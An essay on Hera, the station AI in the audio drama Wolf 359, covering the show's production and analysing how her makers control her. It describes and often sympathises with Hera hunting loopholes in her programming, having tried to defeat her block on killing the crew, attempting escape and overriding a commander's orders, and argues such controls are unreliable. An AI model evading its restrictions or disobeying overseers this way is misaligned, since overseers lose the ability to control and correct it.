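# Hera, the Station AI in the Podcast Wolf 359

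## The series, its makers and its characters

Wolf 359 is a science fiction audio drama podcast created by Gabriel Urbina. Kinda Evil Genius Productions released it in four seasons between August 2014 and December 2017. It is set on the U.S.S. Hephaestus, a research station orbiting Wolf 359, a real red dwarf star just under eight light years from Earth. The fictional company Goddard Futuristics owns the station, employs its crew and built Hera, the sentient AI who runs the station's systems. Hera is one of the four characters on board when the story begins.

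The main story has 61 episodes. The producers also released two long specials and about twenty short pieces. Wolf 359's *Starter Guide*, a page for new listeners, gives the total length as about forty hours.

### Production and funding

Zach Valenti recalls in *The Great Advertising Experiment* (2021) that he and Urbina were fresh out of film school in early 2014, with big stories to tell and no means of filming them. They had grown up on radio plays and full-cast audiobooks, so they tried audio instead. Valenti became a producer, a writer and the lead actor of the series. Sarah Shachat was the third producer and the most frequent writer after Urbina.

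The first three episodes came out together. Sources differ by a day on the date, and time zones may well be the reason. The podcast's feed, Kinda Evil Genius Productions' *Wolf 359*, lists all three between 01:01 and 01:17 UTC on 15 August 2014, when it was still the evening of the 14th in New York. The last episode, *Brave New World*, came out on 25 December 2017. Urbina had announced that date almost a year ahead, in a post on the same news page as Valenti's, and explained that the team had always wanted a story with a definite end and real answers to most of its mysteries.

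Urbina directed nearly all of the show and wrote more than half of it. He wrote 28 of the 48 full episodes from season 2 onward, according to the credits on Wolf 359's *Episode 14* page, which covers season 2, and its pages for seasons 3 and 4. Shachat wrote fourteen, Valenti four, and Emma Sherr-Ziarko, who plays the station's commander, two. Among Hera's biggest episodes, Urbina wrote *Memoria*, which takes place largely inside her memory. Shachat wrote the two-part story *Idle Hands* and *The Devil's Plaything*, and Valenti wrote *Decommissioned*, a short piece about Hera's past. The producers have since posted the recording scripts for all four seasons on Wolf 359's *Episode Outtakes & Bonus Content* page.

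The show's makers paid for the early work with credit cards. Listeners then began to pledge monthly sums through Patreon, a site on which fans pay artists directly, and by the finale their money had cleared the debt and given everyone involved what Valenti calls a modest sum. In late-2017 posts in Wolf 359's *New Content*, the producers promised a mini episode every Monday without a full one, as long as pledges stayed above $4,000 a month. Listeners met the target in September, and eight comic shorts titled *Mission Mishaps* followed. Patreon money also funded the first special, *Change of Mind*, with help from the audio app Spoke, and the second, *Volte Face*. The series carried no advertising until October 2021, nearly four years after it ended.

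### From comic logs to thriller

Wolf 359 begins as an office comedy set on an orbiting space station. Doug Eiffel, the communications officer, keeps audio logs because he would rather talk than work, and listeners learn about the station through his complaints. In the second episode he steals the last tube of toothpaste and barricades himself in the comms room with it, and in the third he schemes to escape a medical examination. The producers describe the show on the Kinda Evil Genius Productions feed as one part space adventure, one part character drama and one part absurdist sitcom.

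In the Wolf 359 guide, the producers acknowledge that the first few episodes can feel very different from the rest, and they recommend episode 9 or 10 to anyone who wants a representative sample. Eiffel's logs give way to scenes with a full cast, many of them without Eiffel. The content warnings are a rough measure of how the story changed. The official summaries for season 2 have none, those for season 3 have one (for gun violence, in *Desperate Measures*), and in season 4 nine of the fifteen full episodes carry one.

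The comedy treats Hera's breakdowns as a running joke. The feed's description lists her as the station's "sentient, often malfunctioning operating system", alongside a stern commander and an insane scientist. A listener who starts at the beginning therefore meets a funny, unreliable computer long before the plot gives any reason to ask why she is unreliable.

### The people on the station

At first, three humans live on the Hephaestus with Hera. Eiffel is a slacker who makes film references even in emergencies. Renée Minkowski (Sherr-Ziarko), the mission's commander, is a former Air Force pilot who follows the rules closely. Alexander Hilbert, the science officer, is a secretive doctor with his own orders. Valenti plays both Eiffel and Hilbert.

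Isabel Lovelace (Cecilia Lynn-Jacobs) commanded the previous crew on the same station and returns in season 2. Season 3 introduces the SI-5, Goddard Futuristics' special operations team. Colonel Warren Kepler (Zach Libresco), who relies on secrets and threats, leads the team. Daniel Jacobi (Noah Masur) handles explosives, and Alana Maxwell (Michelle Agresti) is the AI specialist. Their superior, Marcus Cutter (Scotty Shoemaker), supervises the mission for the company. He is always cheerful and is the series' main villain. His partner, Miranda Pryce, is the scientist behind the company's AIs, including Hera. Michaela Swee plays both Pryce and Hera.

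The plot starts when Eiffel picks up music from deep space, which prompts Hilbert to try to seize the station on the company's behalf. In season 2, Eiffel and Minkowski hold Hilbert prisoner, learn that the company never meant them to come home, and have to decide whether to trust the returning Lovelace. Then a violent change in the star overtakes them all. The SI-5 takes command next, and people die when the old crew mutinies against it. In the last season, the aliens behind the signals make contact, Cutter and Pryce arrive in person and take control of most of the crew's minds, and those who break free set out to stop whatever the two have planned.

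### A character with no body

A film has to show something on screen when a computer talks, but an audio drama does not. Listeners therefore know Hera in the same way they know Eiffel and Minkowski, by voice alone, although the two humans have bodies in the story. Even the difference between a person in the room and a voice from a speaker can change within a scene. In *Change of Mind*, two officers are shouting at each other in the captain's quarters when, halfway through a sentence, their voices take on the sound of a loudspeaker, because the scene has moved to a laboratory where colleagues are eavesdropping. In the laboratory, the two humans are present only as voices, like a station AI.

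Hera's glitching voice sets her apart. It stutters and breaks up electronically in the middle of words, more so when she is damaged or upset. The glitch reminds the listener that she is a machine, but it also sounds much like a human stammer. The series uses it for comedy early on and for distress later.

Listeners can also hear the link between Hera and Pryce, the woman who made her, because Swee voices both, and in audio a character's only physical presence is the actor's voice. Doubling was ordinary practice on a small production (Valenti plays Eiffel and Hilbert, and in *Change of Mind* also Lovelace's second-in-command), so it doesn't by itself show that the link was deliberate. But Hera and Pryce are connected in the story in a way that Eiffel and Hilbert are not, since Pryce made Hera, and the later episodes bring the two women face to face.

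### Rhea, Eris and the company's other AIs

Hera is one of a line of AI products that the company calls "units". In the official summary of *Decommissioned*, she does not yet have her name. She is Unit 214, and she has a second chance to prove her value as "a company asset". The best source on the rest of the line is *Change of Mind*, a special of over two hours about Lovelace's first mission, which reached the main podcast feed in August 2017.

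In *Change of Mind*, Urbina describes Rhea, the AI who ran the Hephaestus on that earlier mission, as a "non-verbal unit" that communicates through beeps and text on small wall consoles. Eris is a very advanced model and can speak. In Greek myth, Rhea is Hera's mother and Eris is the goddess of strife. Mary Kate Wiles plays Eris, while Rhea is a sound effect and is not in the cast list.

Rhea communicates in text, which makes her especially hard to get to know in an audio drama. Listeners hear a beep and the sound of text filling a screen, but they have to work out what she said from the humans' replies. When Lovelace asks to hear about it "when" anything bursts into flame, for example, Rhea evidently queries the word, because Lovelace has to correct it to "if". Samuel Lambert, Lovelace's rule-bound second-in-command, whom the others mock, has something close to a friend in Rhea. Alone with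 her in the comms room, he thanks her for a compliment, returns it, and starts to confide his doubts about the captain.

A message from the company then directs Lambert to Box 953, a machine in storage. The crew put their hands into it, it pierces them, and they wake in a simulation guided by a copy of Cutter's personality, who presents it as a team-building exercise. After a while they seem to wake up back on the station, but they are still in the machine, and "Rhea" is Eris from this point until they really wake. According to the consoles, Rhea rescued them. Lovelace thanks her, and Doctor Hui, the senior astrophysicist, calls her "little one". Hui and Selberg, the doctor (Hilbert under an earlier name), both remark on something odd in Rhea's behaviour, but neither suspects an impostor. Hui's junior colleague Fourier realises that Rhea cannot be inside the box, because nobody ever connected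 it to the station. The beeps then rise and turn into a laugh, and Eris begins to speak.

Cutter's copy describes her as an intelligent virus, built to run psychological tests on the company's crews. She says there are 57 copies of her, one aboard each vessel. She threatens to edit the humans. She offers to delete Fourier's English and give Selberg a "factory reset", and she twice makes ten seconds feel to Hui like a week of solitary confinement, in exchange for two clues. In the last test, Lovelace and Lambert must each press a button, "do" or "don't", without seeing the other's choice. If only Lovelace presses "do", Lambert loses all memory of his beloved rulebooks and any wish to reread them. If only Lambert presses it, everyone will remember him as the commander. If both press it, both die. They both press "don't".

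Having won, Lovelace finds Eris on the bridge in the shape of a young woman, which is how Eris sees a version of herself. Eris apologises for having been rough, says it was how she was designed, and hands over a gun. The simulation cannot end while her personality core, the part that holds her mind, is still running, so Lovelace has to shoot her. Eris does not think this sad. The box will send her memories back to the company for use in the next version, and there are plenty more copies. Lovelace asks about "this you", the one in front of her, and refuses:

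> "Just because someone made you something doesn't mean that's all you're going to be."

This is striking coming from Lovelace, who earlier the same day dismissed Lambert as a tool with no mind of his own, doing whatever the company "programs him to do". Eris answers that the station already has an AI and would have no work for her, and that she has done what she was made for and is finished. When pressed further, she wavers and starts to say that she does not even know something, but Cutter's copy snaps his fingers and ends her mid-sentence.

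The real crew wakes to a printed notice from the machine. The exercise may have fallen short of the company's "asset safety standard", and whoever tears the sheet gives consent to it after the fact. So the company's humans are assets as well. Over dinner they tell Rhea that they missed her too. Selberg reports that no trace of the program remains, and Lovelace begins to ask about "she" and changes it to "it". When Hui calls Eris evil, there is a beep, and Lambert reads out the only words of Rhea's that anyone quotes in the whole script:

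> "It's just the way they programmed her, back off."

Hui apologises at once, which shows that the crew is polite to Rhea, the AI it lives with, and takes her rebuke as it would a colleague's. But Eris, who has a voice and for a moment a face, is the one who hears the plea that an AI might be more than her purpose. Nobody says the same to Rhea, who does the station's chores from the morning alarm to dinner.

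Even within the story, it is unclear how much of this happened. The last scene reveals that the whole episode has been passing through Lovelace's mind years later, while her body rebuilds itself after her apparent death at the end of season 3. Cutter, or her memory of him, tells her that most of it was real once and that her brain has rearranged it into a story. She was not present for some scenes, such as Lambert's talk with Rhea in the comms room. Asked why she came back to this particular day, Lovelace says she needed to remind herself that "you're not just what you were made", and that one can grow, at least when people like Cutter do not interfere.

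## How the company and its scientist control Hera

Wolf 359 tells Hera's history out of order. She resents her own programming in *Am I Alone Now?* (episode 11), released in December 2014. Twelve days later, the show released the first half of the Christmas story in which Hilbert seizes the station and tears out her personality core. The show didn't reveal what the company had done to her before that until season 3. *Need to Know* (episode 35) reveals that she had once tried to defeat the rule that stops her from killing the crew. *Decommissioned*, released between episodes 37 and 38, shows her time as Unit 214, and *Limbo* (episode 40) reveals that she had tried to escape from the place where she was made.

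A listener in 2014 could therefore explain Hera's anger only by her temper, but anyone who replays the first season after hearing the third knows that the company had already shut her away once.

### Escape, cold storage and Cutter's offer

Unit 214's escape attempt is the earliest of these events. It comes to light while Maxwell investigates faults in the station's systems. The subject is painful for Hera, who has a panic attack in the same episode, according to the fan-edited wiki TV Tropes. The attempt shows that she already wanted to leave before she ran a station or had a crew to resent.

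In *Decommissioned*, the company controls the AI who becomes Hera through its power to turn off her consciousness and keep her in cold storage for as long as it likes. Cutter then gives her an ultimatum that she can only accept or refuse, and she goes to the Hephaestus, reprogrammed as Hera. The company's justification is commercial. Wolf 359's synopsis mentions "her value as a company asset", which describes her as property while using a pronoun for a person.

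Cutter recruits humans in much the same way. In *Pagliacci*, the next short piece, Eiffel gets out of jail by making a deal with him. According to TV Tropes' *Characters / Wolf 359*, Goddard Futuristics had a policy of choosing people with flaws who would be easy to do away with. So neither Hera nor Eiffel is in a position to refuse the job, but only Hera's terms include changes to her mind.

The company wants Hera to think that cold storage would leave her "decommissioned", not killed. She can't see the difference, since she would lose consciousness with little hope of regaining it.

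The company can reasonably argue that switching a mind off destroys nothing if everything that made up the mind is still there. People under anaesthetic are unconscious but not dead, and Unit 214 herself came back after being switched off. On this view, a mind dies only when it loses its last chance to wake, and cold storage preserves that chance.

Hera's answer depends on who decides whether she wakes. A doctor puts a patient under intending to wake her, but the company wakes a stored unit only if it finds a use for her. If it never does, she has no more experiences than if someone had wiped the disk, so from her point of view before the switch, the two futures are the same. Cutter's ultimatum also counts against the company's soothing word, because a threat of storage has force only if storage is bad for the unit. That argument shows that storage is a harm but not that it is death, since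 prison is a threat too. However, a prisoner goes on living during the sentence, while Unit 214 would not live through storage.

Indefinite storage does not seem to be death if someone intends to bring Hera back, but it seems very hard to tell from death if nobody does. The company decides whether to bring her back, and it can change its mind without telling her.

The company makes a similar calculation about Hilbert, who is human. His orders include a backup plan for a failed mission, in which the company lets him send everything he knows back to Earth so that his work can continue, then leaves him to die. This plan would preserve only the useful part of him, whereas storage would preserve all of Hera but make no use of her. In both cases, the company disregards whether the person would want it.

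Reprogramming also raises doubt about whether the mind that leaves storage is the one that went in. The series treats Unit 214 and Hera as one person, since the escape attempt is part of Hera's past. But it returns to the puzzle at the start of season 4, when Hera narrates a thought experiment in which someone dies in a swamp, lightning strikes, and a living duplicate appears with all the same memories. The philosopher Donald Davidson made the example famous in 1987 under the name Swampman. It most obviously refers to Lovelace, who has just died and come back. Wil Williams Reviews' *Episode Review* (2017) also describes a clear parallel with Hera, who frequently has to rebuild herself.

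Fanlore's *Wolf 359 (podcast)* quotes a fan who argues that names in the series are about personhood, self-determination and "the right to one's own name". Hera's name only partly fits that reading. It is far better than a number, but she gets it on Cutter's terms, along with the job.

### Hilbert's code and the loophole game

On the Hephaestus, the control comes from closer to hand. *Am I Alone Now?* is a set of short pieces about what each member of the crew does when alone, and Kinda Evil Genius Productions include Hera in that crew without comment: Hilbert tells a joke, Hera plays a game, Eiffel takes a test and Minkowski sends a message. In her piece, Hera laments that the others take her for granted and complains about some new code that Hilbert has patched into her software. Then she turns to Eiffel. TV Tropes' *Awesome / Wolf 359* quotes the lines:

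> "Rules. You hate rules as much as I do, don't you Doug?"

She goes on to describe a game that she thinks he would like. Its name is "Find the Loophole in the Programming".

Hilbert controls Hera here through a patch that restricts what she can do. If Hera is equipment, the patch needs no more justification than a new lock on a cupboard. But the monologue shows that the patch has affected little of her. She can still be bored, feel slighted, enjoy herself, make plans for the distant future and form an opinion of the patch itself. She daydreams about naming colours that have no names, "someday after you're all gone away".

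Here the series distinguishes between restricting an AI's actions and determining her character. An engineer who could decide what Hera wants would not need rules, because she would never try anything he would forbid. The game also depends on her wanting something different from what he wants. A loophole is an action he would have banned if he had thought of it, so to find one, Hera must understand a rule's purpose without sharing it. Each new patch gives her something else to search for loopholes and another reason to resent the man who wrote it.

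Hera's mind and her permissions are less clearly separate than the monologue suggests. Unit 214 became Hera through reprogramming, and Maxwell's later work on her faults raises the question of whether her makers tampered with more than her permissions. In December 2014, though, listeners hear a Hera who can think freely but is restricted in what she can do.

The scene is meant to be frightening. The producers' synopsis advertises "programming loopholes, and the HAL 9000 touch", a reference to the shipboard computer that kills most of its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Hera's own comparison is with Eiffel, and it is fair. He has spent the season dodging rules, which the show treats as comedy. The same trait sounds threatening in Hera, partly because of prejudice and partly because she, unlike Eiffel, controls the air supply.

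### The block on killing

The episode *Need to Know* gives listeners much better evidence for fearing Hera. A technical glitch reveals some of Kepler's secrets to Minkowski, Lovelace, Hera, Jacobi and Maxwell, including that Hera at some point tried to get around the programming that prevents her from killing the crew of the Hephaestus. TV Tropes calls this restriction her "first law", after Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot may not injure a human being. Her makers imposed it to protect the people on board, and it doesn't restrict what she thinks of them.

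TV Tropes lists Hera under "A.I. Is a Crapshoot", its heading for machines that turn on their makers, but argues that she hardly belongs there. It says that she resents taking orders because she is sentient, and that her attempts to break the block come more from "a need for autonomy" than from cruelty. Her history supports this reading. The first time she defied the company, she ran away, and attacking anyone would have been an odd way to escape. She describes her search for loopholes as a game in which any gap in any rule will do. Even a peaceable person might want this block in particular removed, because while it holds, nobody, including Hera, can give her credit for the crew's survival. Others can't tell from outside whether she is gentle or only restrained. If she wants the crew to trust her as they trust each other, she has to be able to hurt them and not do it.

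The argument for fearing Hera starts with the block, which forbids killing. People usually break a rule to do what it forbids, and this one forbids only killing. If Hera wanted freedom in general, she could have started with other restrictions. She runs the systems that keep the humans alive, and even sympathetic contributors to TV Tropes allow that some of her dangerous misunderstandings of orders may have been deliberate. Her daydream about the time after the crew has gone could be about a quiet station or a massacre. The crew's survival so far is no evidence of her goodwill, since the block was in place.

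Much of the disagreement arises because one side is asking what Hera meant and the other is asking what the people around her could safely assume. She could have meant no harm and still given them good reason to be afraid, because they couldn't see her motives and would have had no second chance if they guessed wrong. The later episodes support the kinder view of her motives, since in *Limbo* and *Memoria* she is anxious and lonely, which is hard to reconcile with her being a patient killer. The crew's fear when they learned of the attempt was still reasonable, despite her panic attacks.

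The fear is selective, however, because no human on the station has a block on killing. In the mutiny at the end of season 3, Kepler shoots Lovelace to force a surrender, and Minkowski, who by temperament doesn't want to hurt anyone, shoots Maxwell in cold blood. The violence the crew experiences comes overwhelmingly from people with bodies. If the ability to kill were enough to justify restricting someone's mind, Hera would not be the obvious person to start with.

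### Hilbert takes out the core

Hilbert mutinies in *Deep Breaths* and *Gas Me Twice*, a two-part story released on 24 and 25 December 2014. On Christmas Day, he makes a major discovery about the signals from space and turns on the others. Hera could stop him, or at least warn them, so he rips out her personality core. The station keeps functioning, but a stock computer voice replaces hers, making it clear that she is gone.

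Hilbert had patched Hera before, but this time there is nobody left to look for loopholes. He justifies his actions by his mission, because he has secret orders and she is in the way. Throughout, he treats her as a machine, with code to amend and a part to pull out. But a mistaken theory about AI doesn't fully explain his conduct, since he also experiments on Eiffel, who he has no doubt is human and who carries a dangerous virus called Decima as a result. Hilbert doesn't need to believe that Hera is a mere machine to use her like one, though the belief saves him from having to defend doing so.

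The crew defeats Hilbert, but the damage remains. By *Painfully Ever After*, released in March 2015, the Hephaestus is deteriorating fast, and Eiffel and Minkowski are too short of sleep to trust their own judgement. The station evidently needed more than its automatic functions, which suggests that Hilbert underestimated what he was removing. It doesn't settle whether Hera is a person, since losing either a good computer or a good officer can harm a ship.

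Minkowski then thinks of a way out that could kill them. Hilbert, the prisoner who took Hera apart, is the only person on board who can restore her. He does, but she has less capacity than before and is in constant pain.

Hera wasn't there to be asked whether she wanted this, though she would very probably have said yes. Her friends chose the surgeon and accepted the risk for her when they badly needed her to run the station, and she has to live with the result. She also has to live alongside Hilbert. Cutter had ordered his death, but Eiffel and Minkowski let him live, partly because Eiffel needed him to keep the virus under control.

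### A colleague who has to obey

Eiffel and Minkowski usually treat Hera as one of the crew, though not always well. Eiffel spends part of the first episode complaining about the station's malfunctioning autopilot, by which he means her. He is careless with everybody, and her complaint about being taken for granted could apply to him. When it matters, he talks to her as a friend. He makes her a speech during Hilbert's mutiny, and she uses it on him in *Overture* when he refuses to work with Maxwell: "So be here, and talk to us."

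According to TV Tropes, Hera tends to joke about human bodies when the humans treat her differently for being an AI ("Careful, commander, your biology's showing"). In *Bach to the Future*, the episode after her restoration, she assures Eiffel that she doesn't really see him as "just an experimental meatbag". This is generous of her, given that a human had worked on her mind just days earlier.

Minkowski is more formal. In *The Sound and the Fury*, early in season 1, she and Hera have a fight, and Eiffel tries to make peace but ends up calling one of them obstinate and the other untrustworthy. All three treat it as a quarrel between colleagues. But Minkowski is also the commander. Eiffel can refuse her orders, and constantly does, though it leads to a shouting match. Hera's programming makes her obey until late in season 3. When Minkowski gives them both the same order in the same tone, she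 is managing Eiffel but operating Hera as one would a machine, whether or not she thinks of it that way.

In *Let's Kill Hilbert*, three episodes after the restoration, the crew has to decide what to do with their prisoner, Hilbert. Hera argues her side, as Eiffel and Minkowski do, and has fears and aims of her own. The discussion settles nothing, and one of them takes drastic measures that nearly break up the group. At the end Minkowski gives Hera a pep talk, which is still among Hera's memories when Maxwell goes in to repair her in *Memoria*.

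## Hera's memory, her override and the confrontation with Pryce

Maxwell enters Hera's memory because of previously unnoticed flaws she finds in the station's systems in *Limbo* (episode 40), while most of the crew enjoys a rare break. Hera runs those systems, so the inquiry soon turns to her. Her old escape attempt comes out, she has a panic attack, and then she crashes so badly that the crew may have to replace her.

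Eiffel's reaction shows that Hera is far more to him than a broken appliance. In the same episode, he admits to Minkowski why he went to prison. While drunk, he had kidnapped his daughter, Anne, and crashed the car, which left her deaf and seriously injured other people. Minkowski doesn't know what to say. According to TV Tropes, Eiffel asks her for only one thing: "Tell me Hera's gonna be okay."

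### Inside *Memoria*

TheTVDB's *Memoria* (2020) dates the next episode to 19 October 2016 and lists it at 40 minutes. In the release post, Wolf 359's *Memoria*, the producers call the episode their "biggest, grandest, weirdest episode ever" and thank donors for paying for something so "aggressively weird and personal".

Hera is unresponsive when the episode begins. Maxwell plans to reconstruct her, but first has to find a way through Hera's shifting memory banks. Listeners have already heard some of what she finds there. Besides Minkowski's pep talk, TV Tropes identifies a scene from *Pan-Pan* about counting to ten, when the crew was close to collapse and believed Eiffel was dead, and a montage of lines from across the show. Listeners now learn that Hera was insecure through much of this time and felt cut off from the others. She likes to imagine herself in the room with them, with a human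 body, and is sad when something reminds her that she isn't there.

Maxwell and Hera then confront Hera's anxiety together, inside her memories. Maxwell could get Hera working again by altering those memories, but Hera asks to be allowed to die as herself instead. Maxwell could also overwrite her with a dummy program, which would presumably end her existence but give the crew a working autopilot.

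The two of them discover that Pryce caused the trouble. She had put a line of code into Hera's personality matrix to give her crippling self-doubt, even though Hera is a superbly capable AI. Hera has to overcome that doubt to restart, and she does.

TV Tropes attributes Hera's "numerous malfunctions" to this one line, which is probably too simple, because Hilbert also damaged her when he tore out her core and restored it. But she was already malfunctioning before that, and Pryce's code does explain those earlier faults. The show's oldest running joke about Hera was therefore about the effects of her maker's sabotage.

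Hera consents to only some of the treatment. Nobody can ask her before Maxwell goes in, so Maxwell is like a surgeon with an unconscious patient. Once Hera can answer, she refuses to have her memories changed, even to save her life, but she takes part in the search for the code and the struggle to restart.

Hera had good reason to dread having her mind repaired, whatever she thought of her own abilities. A doctor might object that she is in no state to refuse, since Pryce has tampered with her mind and a patient who thinks she is worthless may turn down treatment because of the illness. But Hera's refusal fits with what she feared long before. In *Decommissioned*, Cutter told her that if she didn't agree to run the Hephaestus, his programmers would work on her personality until she did. He called this "pulling bricks out of the Jenga tower", after the game in which the tower eventually falls.

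If Hera would rather die than let anyone alter her, it isn't obvious why removing the doubt Pryce coded into her should be acceptable, since that code is part of her personality too. The best answer is that Maxwell doesn't simply cut it out. TV Tropes describes what follows as therapy, in which Maxwell teaches Hera to be her own person. Hera changes by understanding what happened to her and acting on it, which is how people usually change without becoming someone else.

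### Why doubt controls her better than rules

Hera can look for loopholes in rules such as Hilbert's patch and the block on killing, but Pryce's code makes her underestimate herself, which leaves her no rule to get around. If she thinks about running away, she may decide to stay because she believes she would only bungle it, even though nobody has forbidden her to go. The decision seems sensible, and being cleverer wouldn't help, because she would still be reasoning from the same false premise.

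The doubt also reinforces itself. When Hera panics, something on the station goes wrong, and the mistake confirms her low opinion of herself. Eiffel then complains about the autopilot, which confirms it again. In this way, her friends help keep Pryce's code working without knowing it exists.

Making Hera doubt her abilities is an odd thing to do to expensive equipment, since a station so close to a star badly needs an autopilot who doesn't panic. Her escape attempt suggests a motive. An AI who has great abilities but doesn't trust them is much less likely to leave and is still useful, whereas making her less capable would have wasted what her makers had built.

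Many people also carry self-doubt that someone else gave them, and nobody calls it programming. The comparison with Hera is fair, but it doesn't excuse Pryce. A parent who belittles a daughter so that she will never dare to leave home is controlling her, even without giving an order. The daughter may at least meet people who think better of her and come to believe them. Hera met such people too, but she crashed even with Minkowski's pep talk in her memory.

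Until Hera learns about the code, she can take her doubt for a fair conclusion from her record of mistakes. Afterwards she knows that Pryce wanted her to have it, whatever her record. Knowing this doesn't remove the doubt, and she still has to struggle against it to restart, but she can now treat it as something that was done to her, much as she treats Hilbert's patches.

### Maxwell's friendship

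Maxwell helps Hera more than anyone else in the series does, though she works for the company that harmed her. When Maxwell first comes aboard, she greets Hera before any of the humans and immediately fixes a couple of her glitches. When Hilbert asks what she is doing, Maxwell replies, "It's very complicated. You wouldn't get it." She talks to Hera as a person, which Hilbert never did, and can repair problems he couldn't.

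In *Desperate Times* (episode 44), the old crew tries to overthrow the SI-5. Maxwell installs code that forces Hera to obey her, suppresses Hera's personality and uses her against her friends, apologising as she does it.

TV Tropes lists Maxwell as a false friend who won Hera's trust to betray it, but notes that both listeners and characters wonder how much of the friendship was real. The discovery in *Memoria* suggests that much of it was. Someone who only wanted a controllable AI would have had good reason to leave Pryce's code alone, or to repair the crashes without telling Hera the cause. Instead, Maxwell helped her find the cause, and Hera became harder to control as a result.

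Kepler needed a working station, so the repair also served the company. Maxwell had learned her way around Hera's mind while helping her, which must have made her better at taking it over. Eiffel never trusted Maxwell, but Hera had talked him into working with her.

Maxwell's apology makes her conduct worse in one respect than Hilbert's, because it shows she knew she was wronging a person. Hilbert had the excuse of being mistaken about what Hera was. Maxwell seems to have been fond of Hera and loyal to Kepler, but her fondness protected Hera only until Kepler's side needed Hera to obey.

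### The override

*Desperate Measures* (episode 45) begins with the mutiny going badly. Hera breaks through Maxwell's code to help Minkowski. Later, she refuses a direct order from Kepler, the station's commander. This is the first time she simply overrides her programming.

Hera had beaten her restrictions before by cleverer means. In *Gas Me Twice*, after Hilbert took control of her during his mutiny, she and Eiffel used a fire to trick him into switching her to emergency mode. Her emergency programming took precedence over his commands and let her direct the fire suppressant wherever she liked, so she dumped liquid nitrogen on him. She stayed within the rules throughout, but Hilbert had not foreseen how they would combine.

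Kepler's order leaves Hera no loophole. It applies to her and she understands it, but she doesn't carry it out. Disobeying is painful and takes enormous effort, as it did on the few occasions in the first season when she overpowered parts of her code. According to TV Tropes, she can override her programming "at least for a short period of time".

So Hera can overcome her restrictions for a while, with great effort, if she cares enough. This makes them unreliable, since they will hold on ordinary days but may fail in the crisis they were meant for. The override still reflects well on Hera, because when she is freest, she uses her freedom to help her commander.

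The override doesn't save the people around her. Kepler shoots Lovelace, Hilbert dies in an explosion, and Minkowski shuts down the engines, ready to let the station fall into the star rather than surrender. Hera had fought her way out of Maxwell's control to help Minkowski, who then shoots and kills Maxwell.

In *Boléro* (episode 46), three of the survivors imagine conversations with the dead: Minkowski with Lovelace, Eiffel with Hilbert, and Hera with Maxwell. Hera is about four years old and, according to TV Tropes, doesn't really understand how to deal with death, but she grieves in the same way as the two humans. She can now find Maxwell only in her own memories, which Maxwell had been walking through weeks earlier.

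Hera mourns Maxwell without forgiving her. She can't learn from the conversation whether their friendship was genuine, because Minkowski shot and killed Maxwell, the only person who could have answered, and Hera has to supply both sides herself.

Jacobi, Maxwell's closest friend, doesn't get over her death either. In *Dirty Work* (episode 53), he needs Hera out of the way, as Hilbert and Maxwell had before him, so he waits until she goes offline for a planned internal reset and takes over the autopilot that stands in for her. He then threatens to blow up the station, with a bomb that doesn't exist, unless Minkowski kills Kepler. Minkowski accepts responsibility for shooting Maxwell but refuses to kill again for him.

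### Pryce brings the method to humans

Pryce and Cutter reach the station in the middle of season 4. Eiffel returns from meeting the aliens to find Cutter aboard, and a brainwashed Minkowski takes Eiffel prisoner. By *Idle Hands* (episode 56), Pryce has put mind-control devices in the crew's heads. Humans controlled this way are always cheerful, feel no pain and have to follow orders.

The producers' synopsis of Wolf 359 describes the humans as "brainwashed" but Hera as "forced to comply with her creator's wishes". The devices change how the humans feel about obeying, so Minkowski serves Cutter contentedly, whereas Hera obeys Pryce unwillingly and is terrified of her. The override had gained Hera little. She could defy Kepler for a time, but Pryce, who knows her mind better than anyone else alive, can still compel her.

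It is hard to say whether Hera or the humans are worse off. Hera suffers and the humans don't, so by the simplest measure she is. But she still knows that she wants something else, so she can help as soon as there is an opening, while Minkowski is contented and has no reason to look for one. Pryce had gone further with the crew of another ship, the Hermes. According to TV Tropes, she lobotomised them and replaced parts of their skulls with machinery because she was bored. Evidently, she was not cruel to Hera only because she thought AIs don't count.

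The humans get free because of their biology. The device doesn't work on Lovelace because the aliens rebuilt her after her death. She once gave Eiffel blood to save his life, and enough of it remains in his body to defeat his device too. He then has to pretend to be brainwashed, though he is a terrible liar. Even Lovelace doesn't believe he has recovered until he makes a speech with so many film references that it could only have come from him.

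In *The Devil's Plaything* (episode 57), he, Lovelace and Hera set out to rescue the others, and Lovelace's blood frees them as well. Jacobi joins them. He had done the company's dirty work for years without complaint, but he will not accept turning people into slaves.

After this, Eiffel and Minkowski know from experience some of what Hera had lived with. They had always sympathised with her, but their own minds had never before been open to anyone else's commands.

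### The fight in Eiffel's mind

In the finale, *Brave New World* (episode 61), the crew must choose between going home and stopping Pryce and Cutter, who intend to wipe out humanity with a version of Decima, Hilbert's virus. The producers released *Making the Final Episode*, a short audio documentary, alongside it. Wolf 359's *Episode 61* describes the documentary as a visit to the studio during the recording. The producers then announced a live question session on Wolf 359 for 15 January 2018, with Urbina, Shachat, Swee and Michelle Agresti, who plays Maxwell, among those answering.

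Pryce needs information that Eiffel has, so she links her mind to his to extract it. Hera joins him there, and they fight Pryce together. The scene reverses the roles in *Memoria*, where a human went into Hera's mind to help her fight what Pryce had planted.

Eiffel realizes that Pryce can't take memories he no longer has, so he gets Hera to erase them. Hera also turns on Pryce, who loses her personality as a result. She tells Pryce, "I'm just going to… hm. Clip your wings a little." TV Tropes calls the line an ironic echo because Hera is repeating Pryce's own phrase to her.

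Hera therefore alters two human minds, one by request and one against its owner's will. If anything justified what she did to Pryce, it was defence, because Pryce was attacking Eiffel and meant to kill everyone on Earth. When Pryce damaged Hera, Hera was threatening nobody and only wanted to leave. That difference is enough to clear Hera of blame. TV Tropes finds it satisfying to hear Hera get the better of her creator, and it is, but it is also uncomfortable because she uses the method that made Pryce a villain.

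Eiffel's case seems easier because he asked for his own memories to be erased and understood why they had to go. The alternative was to give Pryce what she needed. He was under terrible pressure, but it came from Pryce. When a soldier volunteers to hold a bridge, people respect the decision as his own, even if he had few good choices.

But the person who agreed is not around to live with the result. Unlike a patient who regrets an operation, the man who wakes up afterwards can't remember his reasons and has to take other people's word that he wanted this. He spends the end of the episode wondering what the loss means and how far he is still Doug Eiffel. When Hera faced a much smaller change in *Memoria*, she said she would rather die. By the standard she applied to herself, what she has just done to her friend is as bad as killing him.

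Other people had a stake in those memories too. Eiffel had accepted the mission because the company promised to pay for Anne's medical care and education, and his refusal to hurt anyone seems to have come from his guilt over the crash. He could give up his own past, but Anne had no say in whether her father should remember what he did to her. He also lost his recent understanding, from *Shut Up and Listen* (episode 51), of how his careless jokes, including those about Hera being a machine, hurt his friends.

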